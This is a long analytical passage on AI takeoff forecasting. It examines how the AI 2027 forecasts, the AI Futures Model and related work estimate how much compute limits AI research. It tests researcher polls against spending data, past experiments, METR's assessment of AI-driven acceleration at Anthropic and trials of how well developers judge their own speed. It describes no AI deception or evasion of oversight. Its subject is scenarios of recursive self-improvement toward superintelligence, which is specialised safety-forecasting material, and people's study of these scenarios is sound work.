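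The two sources also aren't entirely separate. Forethought thanks Lifland for feedback on the write-up of the interviews, which came out a month before the takeoff forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't say whether they knew the interview results when they chose the 40% and the 3. A forecaster who knows one answer can easily, without meaning to, stop adjusting the other once it looks reasonable.

A third calculation gave a much higher figure, 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways superhuman researchers could speed up the work, such as catching mistakes in an experiment's design or choosing better experiments, guessed a factor for each, and multiplied the factors. They rejected the result because it "feels too high". They had used the same method for the earlier coding milestone, where it gave 5.8 and they settled on 5. The interviewees' factors for individual improvements also multiplied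 to more than their overall estimates, averaging 14 compared with 5. That pattern is a good reason to distrust the 417, but rejecting it left only the two calculations that agreed with each other.

A twofold disagreement is fairly small for numbers this rough. The interviews make it less likely that the true multiplier is in the hundreds and are weak evidence that it is below 25, but they don't confirm the figure of 25.

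### How much the forecast depends on the polls

The multipliers for the two later milestones, 250 and 2,000, are multiples of the 25, so doubling the 25 doubles them and halves the length of the later stages of the takeoff. With every input at its median, the forecast's method gives about ten months from superhuman coding to superintelligence. A multiplier of 50, roughly what the unadjusted polls imply, gives six or seven months. A multiplier of 12.5, close to the interview result after the diversity correction, gives about 17 months. These are simple recalculations from the medians, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulation gives a median of about a year.

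The disagreement over the polls changes the takeoff by several months in either direction. The estimates of how long people would take without AI are far less certain. For the step with the median of 19 years, the 80% range is 2.3 to 380 years. Researchers have experience working with limited compute, but not trying to improve on a superhuman AI researcher. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland said that the multipliers came from rough calculations and surveys. He called the human-only years probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them.

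Kokotajlo and Lifland called the polls informal and nonscientific, acknowledged their small samples and wide error bars, and used them because they were "better than nothing". In December 2025, they added a disclaimer that the whole forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

### Greenblatt's exponent

Other people used the numbers without these warnings. Greenblatt derived a compute elasticity of 0.43 from the takeoff forecast. If people who think 30 times as fast make 7 times the progress, the exponent for speed of thought is log 7/log 30 = 0.57, which leaves 0.43 for compute.

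Greenblatt estimated how much export controls on chips would slow algorithmic research if they cut available compute to a fifth. He himself assumed an exponent of 0.5, which makes research 2.2 times slower with the same human staff. An exponent of 0.43 makes it 2.0 times slower, and he settled on about 2. The unadjusted Slack median would make it only 1.4 times slower.

Greenblatt expected a larger effect once AI does all the research, because a shortage of chips would then also reduce the number of AI researchers a company could run. In the takeoff forecast, 30 times as many researchers make research 3 times faster, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.32. Adding this to 0.43 gives 0.75, so a fivefold cut in compute makes research 3.3 times slower. Greenblatt's exponents give the same total. He rounded up to 3.5 because he expected experiments to depend even more on compute by then and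 thought that fewer chips might also slow each AI researcher.

This is a sensible use of an elasticity, and a fivefold cut is closer to what the Slack group considered than a thirtyfold one is. Greenblatt said the 0.43 came from AI 2027's survey numbers, but only about half of it does. The Slack median accounts for 0.22. The reduction from 60% to 40% adds 0.18, and the remaining 0.03 comes from the arithmetic slip, partly offset by rounding 6.6 up to 7. The 0.43 is therefore weak support for his 0.5, because much of it is another forecaster's guess.

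### The replacement of the takeoff model

At the end of December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced the takeoff model with the one in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Its median takeoff is slower, mainly because they changed how they estimate the rate at which AIs get better at choosing and interpreting experiments. They didn't attribute the slower takeoff to any problem with the compute polls, and the new model still takes its compute elasticity from a poll of researchers.

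## The researcher poll in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which succeeded the AI 2027 forecasts, simulates AI progress from the 2010s to superintelligence. Takeoff starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. The earlier timeline model counted only labor as an input to software progress. According to the AI Futures Project, adding experiment compute delayed the median date for the old coding milestone by about a year, a fifth of the total change between the two models.

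The modelers polled AI researchers to estimate one of the new model's parameters, "slowdown from 10x less experiment compute". The announcement doesn't report how many people answered or how far they disagreed, and it leaves the reasoning behind individual parameters to the model's website. Another survey for the model, about differences in skill between researchers, had 12 responses, and the modelers said to take them "with a huge grain of salt".

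One of the modelers explained that in the model, ten times the experiment compute makes research about 2.5 times as productive, a value based on interviews and surveys. The same person treated a tenfold cut in compute as a 2.5-fold slowdown, which would leave researchers with 40% of their speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose the same figure for AI 2027 after lowering their Slack median from 60%. New respondents may have confirmed the old guess, or the modelers may have kept it and treated the surveys as loose support. Anyone who thought the original adjustment went too far will probably object to this one too.

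### From the answers to experiment throughput

The model combines experiment compute and coding labor into experiment throughput, the rate at which a company gets experiments done. In a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kwa summarized the equations. Throughput is a CES function with diminishing returns added to both inputs:

throughput = [*w* × (*C*^ζ)^ρ + (1 − *w*) × (*L*^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

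*C* is experiment compute and *L* is coding labor, both set to 1 today, and *w* is the weight on compute. The median for ζ is 0.65, so ten times the compute counts as only 4.5 times the input. Labor has an exponent of 0.5, so having a hundred times as many coders is equivalent to having coders who are ten times as fast. The median for ρ is −0.155, which is close to zero, the value at which the ceilings disappear.

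The modelers also had to estimate how fast research could go with unlimited coding labor on today's chips. Lifland recalled on AXRP a limit of about 15 times today's speed. Setting the formula's ceiling, *w*^(1/ρ), to 15 gives *w* a value of about 0.66.

These two answers can't determine three unknowns, *w*, ρ and ζ. The reported medians also imply that unlimited compute with today's coders would make research about 1,000 times as fast. That number is so round that I suspect the modelers assumed it directly. If they did, the limits of 15 and 1,000 together determine ρ and *w*, and the poll determines only ζ.

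With these values, ten times the compute gives 2.6 times the throughput, and a hundred times as many coders give 2.0 times, as the modelers say they assume. A tenth of the compute leaves 36% of the speed, a little less than the 40% above.

Throughput approaches its limit of 15 very slowly. Ten thousand times as many coders give only 3.5 times today's throughput, and a million times as many give 5.2. The limit is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 2 to 201.

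### From throughput to software progress

The modelers define research effort as throughput multiplied by research taste. Taste here covers choosing experiments, learning from them, and setting the direction of research. A company with five times better taste gets five times as much out of each experiment on the same chips.

The limit of 15 therefore applies only to coding. Better taste can push research well past it without new chips, up to a separate limit on taste. This is why Lifland expects a very fast takeoff, if one happens, to come mostly from taste.

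Research effort then improves software according to

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1−β) × effort

where *S* is software efficiency, the amount of ability a company gets from a given amount of training compute, and β again stands for how quickly ideas get harder to find. A footnote in the announcement implies a median β of about 0.315. At that value, making software ten times as efficient takes about twice as much accumulated research effort.

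In the last step, the model multiplies software efficiency by training compute to get effective compute, its measure of ability. AIs' taste improves as effective compute grows, which completes the feedback loop. The same footnote implies that each tenfold gain in effective compute raises taste by a factor of 10^0.248, or about 1.8. If that exponent were larger than β, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of research speed quicker than the last, which the modelers call a taste-only singularity. With median parameters, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before, but in 38% of simulations the doublings get faster.

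The poll affects β indirectly. The modelers fit β to history by comparing past research effort with past software progress, rather than asking researchers for it. Experiment compute has grown very fast, so if compute matters a lot to research, effort must have grown very fast too. That would mean the same software progress took more effort, so β must be higher.

I roughly recalculated this effect, keeping the two limits and the modelers' current growth rates of about threefold a year for experiment compute and twofold for human labor. If researchers would keep 60% of their speed with a tenth of the compute, as the Slack group said, ζ falls to 0.33 and β to about 0.20. Because this β is below 0.248, the median case becomes a taste-only singularity, in which each doubling takes 12% less time than the last. If researchers would keep only 25%, each doubling takes about 50% longer than the last.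 A full refit might change these figures, but whether the median case is a taste-only singularity seems to depend on whether researchers would keep 60% or 40% of their speed.

### Which forecasts depend on the poll

The date of the Automated Coder depends mostly on parameters other than the poll's. In his notes on the model's sensitivity analysis, Kwa names three that have a large effect on it: the current doubling time of METR's time horizon, whether later doublings get easier, and the horizon an AI needs to replace coders. For takeoff, he lists the poll's parameter and the limit for unlimited coding labor among those that could make the period from Automated Coder to superintelligence longer than six and a half years.

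In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa cut the 33 parameters to 8 and predicted similar dates. He gave labor between 12% and 35% of the combined exponent on labor and compute, well below the 0.55 he uses elsewhere. This leaves compute with an exponent between 0.52 and 0.88, so a tenfold cut in compute would leave 13% to 30% of research speed. He describes his parameters as basically educated guesses, drawn from other models and from asking around. Varying labor's share had little effect on when AI would automate 99% of AI research, because both inputs grow quickly in his model.

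That holds only while both keep growing. The poll matters little for estimating an arrival date if compute growth is assumed to continue, but it matters for forecasting what happens if that growth stops.

Kwa also dropped the ceilings and used constant exponents. The plausible range for ρ in the AI Futures Model includes zero, so he asked Lifland why the team hadn't simply chosen zero. Lifland answered that with ρ at zero, unlimited compute would give unlimited progress even with a fixed number of researchers, which he found implausible. Kwa found it less implausible. He thinks a company with unlimited compute would reach superintelligence in days to weeks, 100 to 1,000 times faster than otherwise, and could go much further after that.

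His other argument seems stronger to me. The ratio of labor to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the period he forecasts, so the choice makes little difference to the results. With the limits above, 100 times as many coders would double throughput, while constant exponents with the same starting values would multiply it by 2.2.

The team's own attempts to improve the dates have focused on how capable an Automated Coder must be. In a later update, the AI Futures Project proposed setting this level based on how much AI speeds up software engineers or on AI companies' revenue, because people disagree widely about how to extrapolate time horizons. About three months after the model's release, it reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

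### If compute stopped growing in 2027

One of the modelers used the model, with Kokotajlo's original parameters, to project what would happen if experiment compute and training compute both stopped growing. By default, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 and superintelligence follows 1.33 years later. If growth stops at the start of 2027, the Automated Coder arrives in 2039, twelve years after the stop instead of three, and the takeoff to superintelligence lasts well over five years.

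The result depends heavily on when growth stops. If growth stops at the start of 2029 instead, the Automated Coder arrives in March 2031, about 2.2 years after the halt rather than 1.2, and the takeoff lasts four years. A halt only withholds chips that would have come later, so the loss is small at first and builds up.

The modeler also explained the long delay with a hand calculation in which the poll is central. Experiment compute grows two- to threefold a year now and in the near future. If ten times the compute gives 2.5 times the research effort, this growth multiplies effort by 1.3 to 1.55 a year. Growth in human labor multiplies it by another 1.1 to 1.2. Compute therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth in effort, and without compute growth, software efficiency growth would fall over several years toward 30% of its normal rate. Software might progress at about half its normal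 speed on average over the first twelve years. Larger training runs, which supply roughly the other half of AI progress, would also stop contributing, so overall progress would be about four times slower.

With the Slack group's figure of 60%, compute would account for about 57% of the growth in effort, and software growth would fall toward 43% of normal. If a tenfold cut in compute left researchers with 25% of their speed, software growth would fall toward 21%. These differences are large after several decades but matter less over ten years, because the decline is gradual and the loss of larger training runs doesn't depend on the poll.

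The same halt in the growth of experiment compute would have a larger effect in the model by Whitfill and colleagues. That model has no labor term, so nothing would offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and the growth rate for algorithms would fall toward zero. In the AI Futures Model, more researchers and better AI would keep software improving.

The nine-year delay is already somewhat out of date. Kokotajlo now expects the Automated Coder in mid-2028, so a halt in January 2027 would come closer to its arrival, much as the 2029 halt did under the old settings. That halt would probably delay the Automated Coder by far less than nine years.

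### A tenfold cut during takeoff

In 2026 a member of the team used the model to estimate the effect of a much harsher measure, in which an AI company loses 90% of the compute it uses for experiments, automated researchers and final training runs, and then gets no more. In the median result, takeoff takes about six times as long as it would if the company kept all its chips but got no more, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

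The calculation required a change to the model. Forecasters usually multiply all the training compute a company has ever used by its current software efficiency, but this method handles a sudden cut in compute badly. If the cut applies to the accumulated total, the company's best AI instantly becomes less capable in the calculation, even though the company still has it. If the cut applies only to new compute, every later software improvement also upgrades old training runs, so the method greatly understates the harm from the cut.

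The new version treats AI progress as one continuous training run. Ability, measured in effective compute *E*, grows by *T* × *S* per year, where *T* is the rate of training and *S* is software efficiency. A better algorithm makes future training more effective but doesn't improve training the company has already done. Real companies sometimes have to start from scratch, which would set them back more if they had fewer chips, so a real cut in chips would probably slow takeoff somewhat more than it does in the model.

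Right after the cut, ability grows at a tenth of its former rate, because *T* is ten times smaller. Software continues to improve, though, and the growth rate of ability recovers until it equals the growth rate of software efficiency. Suppose that the company with fewer chips then progresses *N* times more slowly than the other company did at the same ability. It has a tenth of the training compute, so it can only have reached that ability with better software, 10/*N* times as efficient. Finding such software is harder, which slows it further by a factor of (10/*N*)^β. If the cut also reduces research effort by a factor of *k*, then *N* = *k* × (10/*N*)^β, or

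*N* = *k*^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))

If ideas never get harder to find, β is 0 and the slowdown is just *k*. If they get harder very quickly, *N* approaches 10, since better software can no longer make up for missing chips.

| Research effort falls by | Takeoff slowdown if β = 1 | Takeoff slowdown if β = 0.315 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.67 times (60% left) | 4.1 times | 2.6 times |
| 2.5 times (40% left) | 5.0 times | 3.5 times |
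| 4 times (25% left) | 6.3 times | 5.0 times |

With β = 1, the formula considerably reduces the effect of errors in the poll, so a 2.4-fold range in the answers becomes a 1.5-fold range in the result. With β at the model's own median of about 0.315, the same range in the answers makes the result vary almost twofold.

The poll's figure of 2.5 would give an *N* of only 3.5 at that median, rather than 6, because the poll is about research today, whereas *k* applies to research in the middle of a takeoff. Once AI coders are plentiful, throughput depends mostly on compute, and a tenfold compute cut reduces it by a factor of up to 10^0.65, or about 4.5, which gives an *N* of 5.4. In the simulations with median parameters, *N* ranges from 5.2 to about 6, depending on how capable the AIs are when the cut happens. If the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder, the median *N* is about 5.

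Because the poll determines ζ, errors in the answers grow again when the model extrapolates from today's research to research during takeoff. The same rough recalculation as before gives an *N* of about 2.8 for an answer of 60% and about 8 for an answer of 25%. These two answers span more than the 80% interval, so in practice there is very little damping.

The team member attributes most of the uncertainty in *N* to the current rate of software progress and names the polled elasticity as the other main factor. Estimates of the rate range from Whitfill and colleagues' finding that algorithms get about 3.5 times as efficient per year, through METR's figure of 5, to the perhaps 10 assumed in the team member's calculation. Slower progress from the same effort means a higher β and a larger *N*. But *N* can't be smaller than *k*, so if a cut during takeoff reduced effort by a factor of 4.5, no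 rate of software progress could reduce the slowdown to 3.5. The answer about compute must therefore matter a lot, at least for the low end of the interval.

The formula also accounts for the effect of Larsen and Dean's cap on training runs, which the earlier calculation left out. The cap would reduce their hypothetical company's research compute by a factor of 4.3. With ζ = 0.65 and the median β, a year's progress during takeoff would take about 2.9 years, compared with 18 to 23 months when only the research slows down.

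### Human answers and superhuman researchers

In his comments on the model, Kwa objected that the estimates behind experiment throughput all concern people who get ten times the compute or unlimited labor, but the model applies them to superhuman AI researchers. Such researchers might learn to run experiments with much less compute, or coordinate so well that returns diminish less as more of them are added. Kwa wasn't sure whether this differed from giving them better research taste.

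The modelers agreed that the penalties for adding labor should ideally differ between AIs and people. That answers the point about coordination but not the one about experiments that need less compute. I think Kwa's own doubt mostly answers the second point. In the model, an AI that learns twice as much from the same chips has twice the taste, so lowering ζ as well would count the same advantage twice. The modelers would still need to know that their estimate of AI taste includes this skill. They base it on how much the best researchers at a company outperform the median ones, and on how quickly AIs have passed through the human range in other fields. Both measures could leave out a method of saving compute that no person has thought of.

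Lifland expects companies with vast amounts of AI labor to move toward ideas that need fewer experiments, a shift the model leaves out. He puts the chance of a takeoff within three years at 60%, compared with 43% in the model, partly because of this shift but more because AI could speed up chipmaking and the rest of the economy.

Another commenter's objection implies the opposite, that a poll about today's research would understate the damage from a compute shortage. The commenter argues that researchers acquire taste by watching experiments, and that this taste becomes outdated as the field moves on to larger models and new methods. In the model, AIs' taste depends on effective compute and not directly on how many experiments they have seen. If the commenter is right, a shortage would reduce both the number of experiments and AIs' skill at choosing them.

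The model also fixes the shares of compute that go to experiments, training and AI coders. When asked why the model doesn't let the company choose the best split, one of the modelers said the team had expected this change to matter less than other improvements, and that "best" had no obvious definition. With an ideal split, moving one chip from AI coders to experiments would leave the speed of research unchanged, and the modeler was willing to bet that this isn't true in the model. A company short of experiment compute would presumably move some chips over. The poll doesn't measure that response, because its question covers only what researchers would lose if their experiment compute shrank.

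## Checking the self-reports against spending, experiments and measured progress

If a shortage of GPUs limits research as much as some researchers say, companies' spending should reflect it. A company that gets more from an extra dollar of compute than from an extra dollar of salaries can shift money to compute until both add the same amount. Its spending is therefore evidence of how much its research depends on each input, and this evidence doesn't require researchers to guess how they would work with a tenth of the chips.

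### What companies bought as compute got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected fewer than 30 company-years of data on staff, wages, compute and GPU rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff, σ, from how each company's mix of the two changed as compute became much cheaper relative to wages.

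If the relative price of compute falls tenfold, a company that minimizes its costs will multiply its research compute per employee by 10^σ. If σ is 1, compute per employee rises tenfold and compute's share of the budget stays the same. If σ is below 1, that share shrinks, because cheap chips are of little use without more people. If σ is above 1, the share grows.

Compute's share grew, and Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, at 2.58. At that value the two are substitutes, so enough labor could speed up research without limit even with a fixed stock of chips.

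This first estimate treats all compute alike, though researchers may need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate using the number of near-frontier experiments, defined as research compute divided by training compute. Model size grew faster than chip prices fell, so the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

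In the dispute over a ceiling, Davidson puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to a σ between 0.83 and 1. With the wider of Whitfill and Wu's two sets of standard errors, which allows for guesswork in the data, the 95% range is about 1.3 to 3.9 for their first estimate and has an upper limit of about 0.7 for their second. Davidson's range falls between the two. He is too pessimistic about how easily labor can replace compute if the first estimate is right, and too optimistic if the second is.

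Companies don't publish their research compute, so for the second estimate Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes each company appear to have had the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, so the regression can't detect how companies responded to the price of experiments. The −0.10 instead reflects how little headcount moved with prices once training compute is held fixed. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

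The first estimate has problems too. A commenter on an early version of the study pointed out that its data implied that OpenAI spent about $30 million on research compute in 2024, when the company had spent at least $1 billion. Whitfill and Wu replied that a shortfall doesn't bias the estimate if it is unrelated to prices. That is mathematically correct, but the shortfall is unlikely to have also been thirtyfold in 2016, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit.

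### The ninefold mismatch

As a simpler check, another commenter guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5, while doubling its GPUs would multiply output by only 1.18. These guesses imply exponents of log2(1.5) = 0.58 for labor and log2(1.18) = 0.24 for compute. The compute exponent is very close to what the AI 2027 polls implied, since it would leave researchers with 58% of their speed after a tenfold cut in compute.

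If the exponents are constant, a company gets the most for its money by dividing its budget in proportion to them. Anthropic should therefore spend about $2.45 on researchers for every dollar of research compute. The commenter put the real figure at around $0.28, about a ninth of that, and concluded that one of the assumptions behind Whitfill and Wu's method must be false.

The mismatch depends heavily on what counts as spending on labor. Whitfill and Wu cited The Information's figures for OpenAI in 2024, which were $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. Elsewhere in the study, they assume that salary is 40% of total pay at companies like OpenAI and that most of the rest is stock. If the $700 million covers only salary, OpenAI's labor would have cost $1.75 billion. The table shows the mismatch in each case and the compute elasticity that the spending would imply if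 the two exponents add up to 1.

| Labor cost per dollar of research compute | Mismatch with the guesses | Implied compute elasticity | Speed left with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.28 (guess for Anthropic) | 9 times | 0.78 | 17% |
| $0.70 (OpenAI, salaries only) | 3.5 times | 0.59 | 26% |
| $1.75 (OpenAI, if salaries are 40% of pay) | 1.4 times | 0.36 | 43% |

All three rows imply that compute matters more than the commenter's guesses or the unadjusted Slack median suggest. The AI 2027 forecasters' adjusted figure of 40% is close to the last row, which mildly supports adjusting the answers in that direction.

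This spending evidence is only mild because companies can't buy researchers the way they buy GPU-hours. A company that raises its offer to attract one more top researcher may have to raise everyone else's pay too, so the hire costs more than the salary. Rapid hiring also disrupts a team. Both effects would keep spending on labor below what its exponent justifies, which would make the elasticities in the table too high. Whitfill and Wu agreed that such hiring costs could bias their own estimates. On the other hand, the payroll includes sales and operations staff, whose pay shouldn't count as research labor.

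### How much compute past advances took

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ because only one assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Past advances are more direct evidence about that assumption than budgets are.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024, and added up the compute used for experiments in the papers that introduced them. About half of the improvements needed at most eight H100s, and about half needed no more operations than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. A quarter needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and required only a brief test, though sometimes on many GPUs at once.

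Barnett's count makes it unlikely that research would stop without giant clusters, but it doesn't support Barnett's conclusion that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The count leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the earlier work that each paper built on. If a laboratory runs 20 failed experiments for every success, it can still make every discovery on the list with a tenth of its chips, but it may wait ten times as long for each one. Compute elasticity can therefore be high even when experiments are small.

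The growth rates in the same data are more informative. The number of operations behind a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the number used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold. Published experiments therefore shrank relative to the frontier by a factor of about 1.8 every year, or more than fiftyfold over seven years, yet companies still found the results worth using. That counts against the view that only near-frontier experiments matter. But the researchers may have lacked the resources for larger experiments, and companies may have run the large tests later in private. If Barnett's trend continues, a typical innovation would take about 1,000 H100s by 2028.

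In the Epoch AI guest post, a University of Chicago team weighed advances by their size instead of counting them. The team trained a small, 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and measured how much more compute it would need to do equally well without a given improvement. Three improvements that help at any scale, including FlashAttention, together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, did not reduce it. For the transformer, the team relied on published results, which put the gain at 10 to 50 times at large scale. The team estimates that compute-dependent advances like the transformer account for perhaps 99% of all gains so far.

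These tests can't support that conclusion. The team tested models of only one small size, so it learned which improvements don't help at that size but not how any of them behave at larger scale. The 99% also comes almost entirely from one invention, since almost every compute-dependent advance the team found was the transformer or a variant of it.

The transformer came from experiments that used little compute. By Barnett's figures, its inventors used 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine whose eight GPUs together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. At its full rated speed, one H100 would do the same work in about 11 hours. An idea can therefore take little compute to find even if it helps mostly at large scale.

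*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason why such discoveries, made with little compute, might be exceptions. It estimates that algorithms have improved efficiency by a factor in the tens of thousands for frontier developers, and by far less for developers of small models. If the advantage of a better design grows with scale, a researcher who compares two designs on small models will see little difference and may discard the better one. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that practitioners report many ideas that work in small experiments and then fail in large ones. Scher concludes that the extent to which compute limits frontier research "is not publicly established".

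US export controls kept the best chips from DeepSeek, so there is evidence for its shortage beyond its own reports. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the Chicago team's paper, quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the problem but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Yet the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million on better chips for a Llama model that was no stronger. So DeepSeek was making unusually good progress on algorithms even though its chief executive named compute as the binding constraint. However, its GPU-hour figure excludes the experiments that made the final run so efficient, which may have taken many more.

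### Training compute and measured ability

Forecasters have measurements of the direct effect of training compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested this part of their time-horizon model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained models of several sizes in nearly the same way, so differences in ability within a family come mostly from compute.

On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. Whitfill and colleagues report that a single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after they corrected for how well each developer had balanced model size against data. They inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the uncorrected lines flattened a little at the top. Still, this is decent evidence that larger training runs increase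 ability at a steady rate.

The other half of the model, in which experiment compute drives algorithmic progress, has not been tested this way. OpenAI's compute and the time horizon of AI agents both grew exponentially between 2018 and 2025, at nearly the same rate, but a model with researchers as the only input would fit equally well if their number also grew exponentially. Whitfill and colleagues point out that the choice between these models hardly matters for their forecast if hiring slows along with compute. Such a slowdown in hiring seems plausible, since a company that can't raise money for chips will probably also hire less. The choice matters a great deal if AI takes over the labor, because labor can then keep growing after compute stops growing.

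### A test from inside Anthropic

By 2026, AI systems were doing enough of Anthropic's work to provide a rough natural experiment on what happens when a company gets much more labor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and on about 15 interviews.

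METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main benchmark estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

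If extra labor helped only when experiments grew in proportion, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, AI labor could not have doubled the pace of progress on its own. Either the additional labor used the chips more productively, or Anthropic's experiment compute also grew much faster than before.

Tadepalli (2026) argues for the second explanation in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, and the company has a strong reason to give them proportionally more chips. With Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute, labor then accounts for 55% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI, which reduces AI's share of the total from 80% to 44%.

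Tadepalli's argument assumes Anthropic did what a sensible company would have done, but Anthropic may have had trouble doing so. Chips for experiments have to come from training runs, paying customers or suppliers with long waiting lists, so each additional chip may cost more than the last. The true figures would settle the matter, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

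Some of the staff METR interviewed complained about compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one researcher as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code. This is compatible with METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck, because a researcher has to work within the GPUs that managers assign, while the company can assign more. But it suggests that compute becomes the binding constraint for individuals as AI takes over the coding, which is what most of Forethought's interviewees had predicted.

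We could estimate the compute elasticity from the measured speedup if we knew how much more productive labor had become. Suppose that half of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which grew at their old pace. For overall progress to double, software progress must have tripled. If experiment compute also grew at its old pace, labor must have become about seven times as productive with an elasticity of 0.45, or about four times with the Slack group's elasticity of 0.22. If Anthropic increased experiment compute in step with labor, three times would be enough in both cases. If overall progress sped up by only 1.4 times, METR's lower figure, labor would need to have become between about two and three times as productive in all these cases. These calculations ignore that ideas get harder to find.

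Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask AI companies to publish the missing numbers, including how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. They also calculate that AI would keep accelerating its own progress without growth in outside inputs, such as staff and training compute, only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at about 9% since the launch of coding agents. That estimate relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, so its accuracy depends on how well people judge their own speed.

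### How well developers judge their own speed

METR tested this in a randomized trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took about 20% longer with AI. The ratio of their time with AI to their time without it was therefore about 1.5 times what they believed.

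METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025 but considers its results unreliable, because many developers refused to take part if it meant doing some of their work without AI. Those who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse. The raw results were a speedup of 18% for developers who returned from the first trial and 4% for new recruits. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* puts the overall speedup at 6% and notes that developers reported much larger speedups. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

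Similar doubts apply to surveys of company staff. When Anthropic cited a survey of its employees in a risk report of February 2026, METR (2026) replied that the results provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Later that year, a new model was reported to have made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guessed that the model was equivalent to having staff work about 1.55 times as fast.

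Part of that gap may be a matter of definition. Kwa notes that individual researchers can gain more than the whole company does, because research also needs compute. With a labor exponent of 0.55, staff who are four times as productive make research only 2.1 times as fast, and staff who are 1.55 times as productive make it 1.3 times as fast.

Skeptics can also overcorrect. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR's October estimate for Anthropic was about 2. The models had improved since Greenblatt's forecast, and the estimate of 1.4 for all developers is much closer to his range, so the comparison does little to confirm the employees' figure. But the 2025 trial doesn't justify dividing every self-report by the same factor.

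### From errors about tools to errors about compute

An error as large as the one in the trial would matter a lot in the compute polls. Suppose researchers say they would keep 40% of their speed with a tenth of the compute, but are wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The true figure is then between 27% and 60%, and researchers who think 30 times as fast on the same chips would make between 4 and 14 times the progress. That range covers most of the disagreement among forecasters about what the polls mean. Polling more people wouldn't correct such an error, because the developers in the trial were wrong on average, not just individually.

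Some causes of the error probably don't carry over to reports about compute. Working with AI can feel easier even when it takes longer, because the developer types less and spends more of the time waiting or reading. A lack of GPUs is easier to notice, because researchers know how long a training run took and how long they waited for a machine, and the cluster logs both.

In another way the compute question is harder. The developers misjudged the difference AI made even though they had just done about 15 tasks each, some with AI and some without. Hardly any researcher has done comparable projects with all of their usual compute and with a tenth of it. Researchers know how long their experiments take, but they would also have to estimate which experiments they would drop, how they would redesign the rest, and how much they would learn from what was left, and logs don't record any of this.

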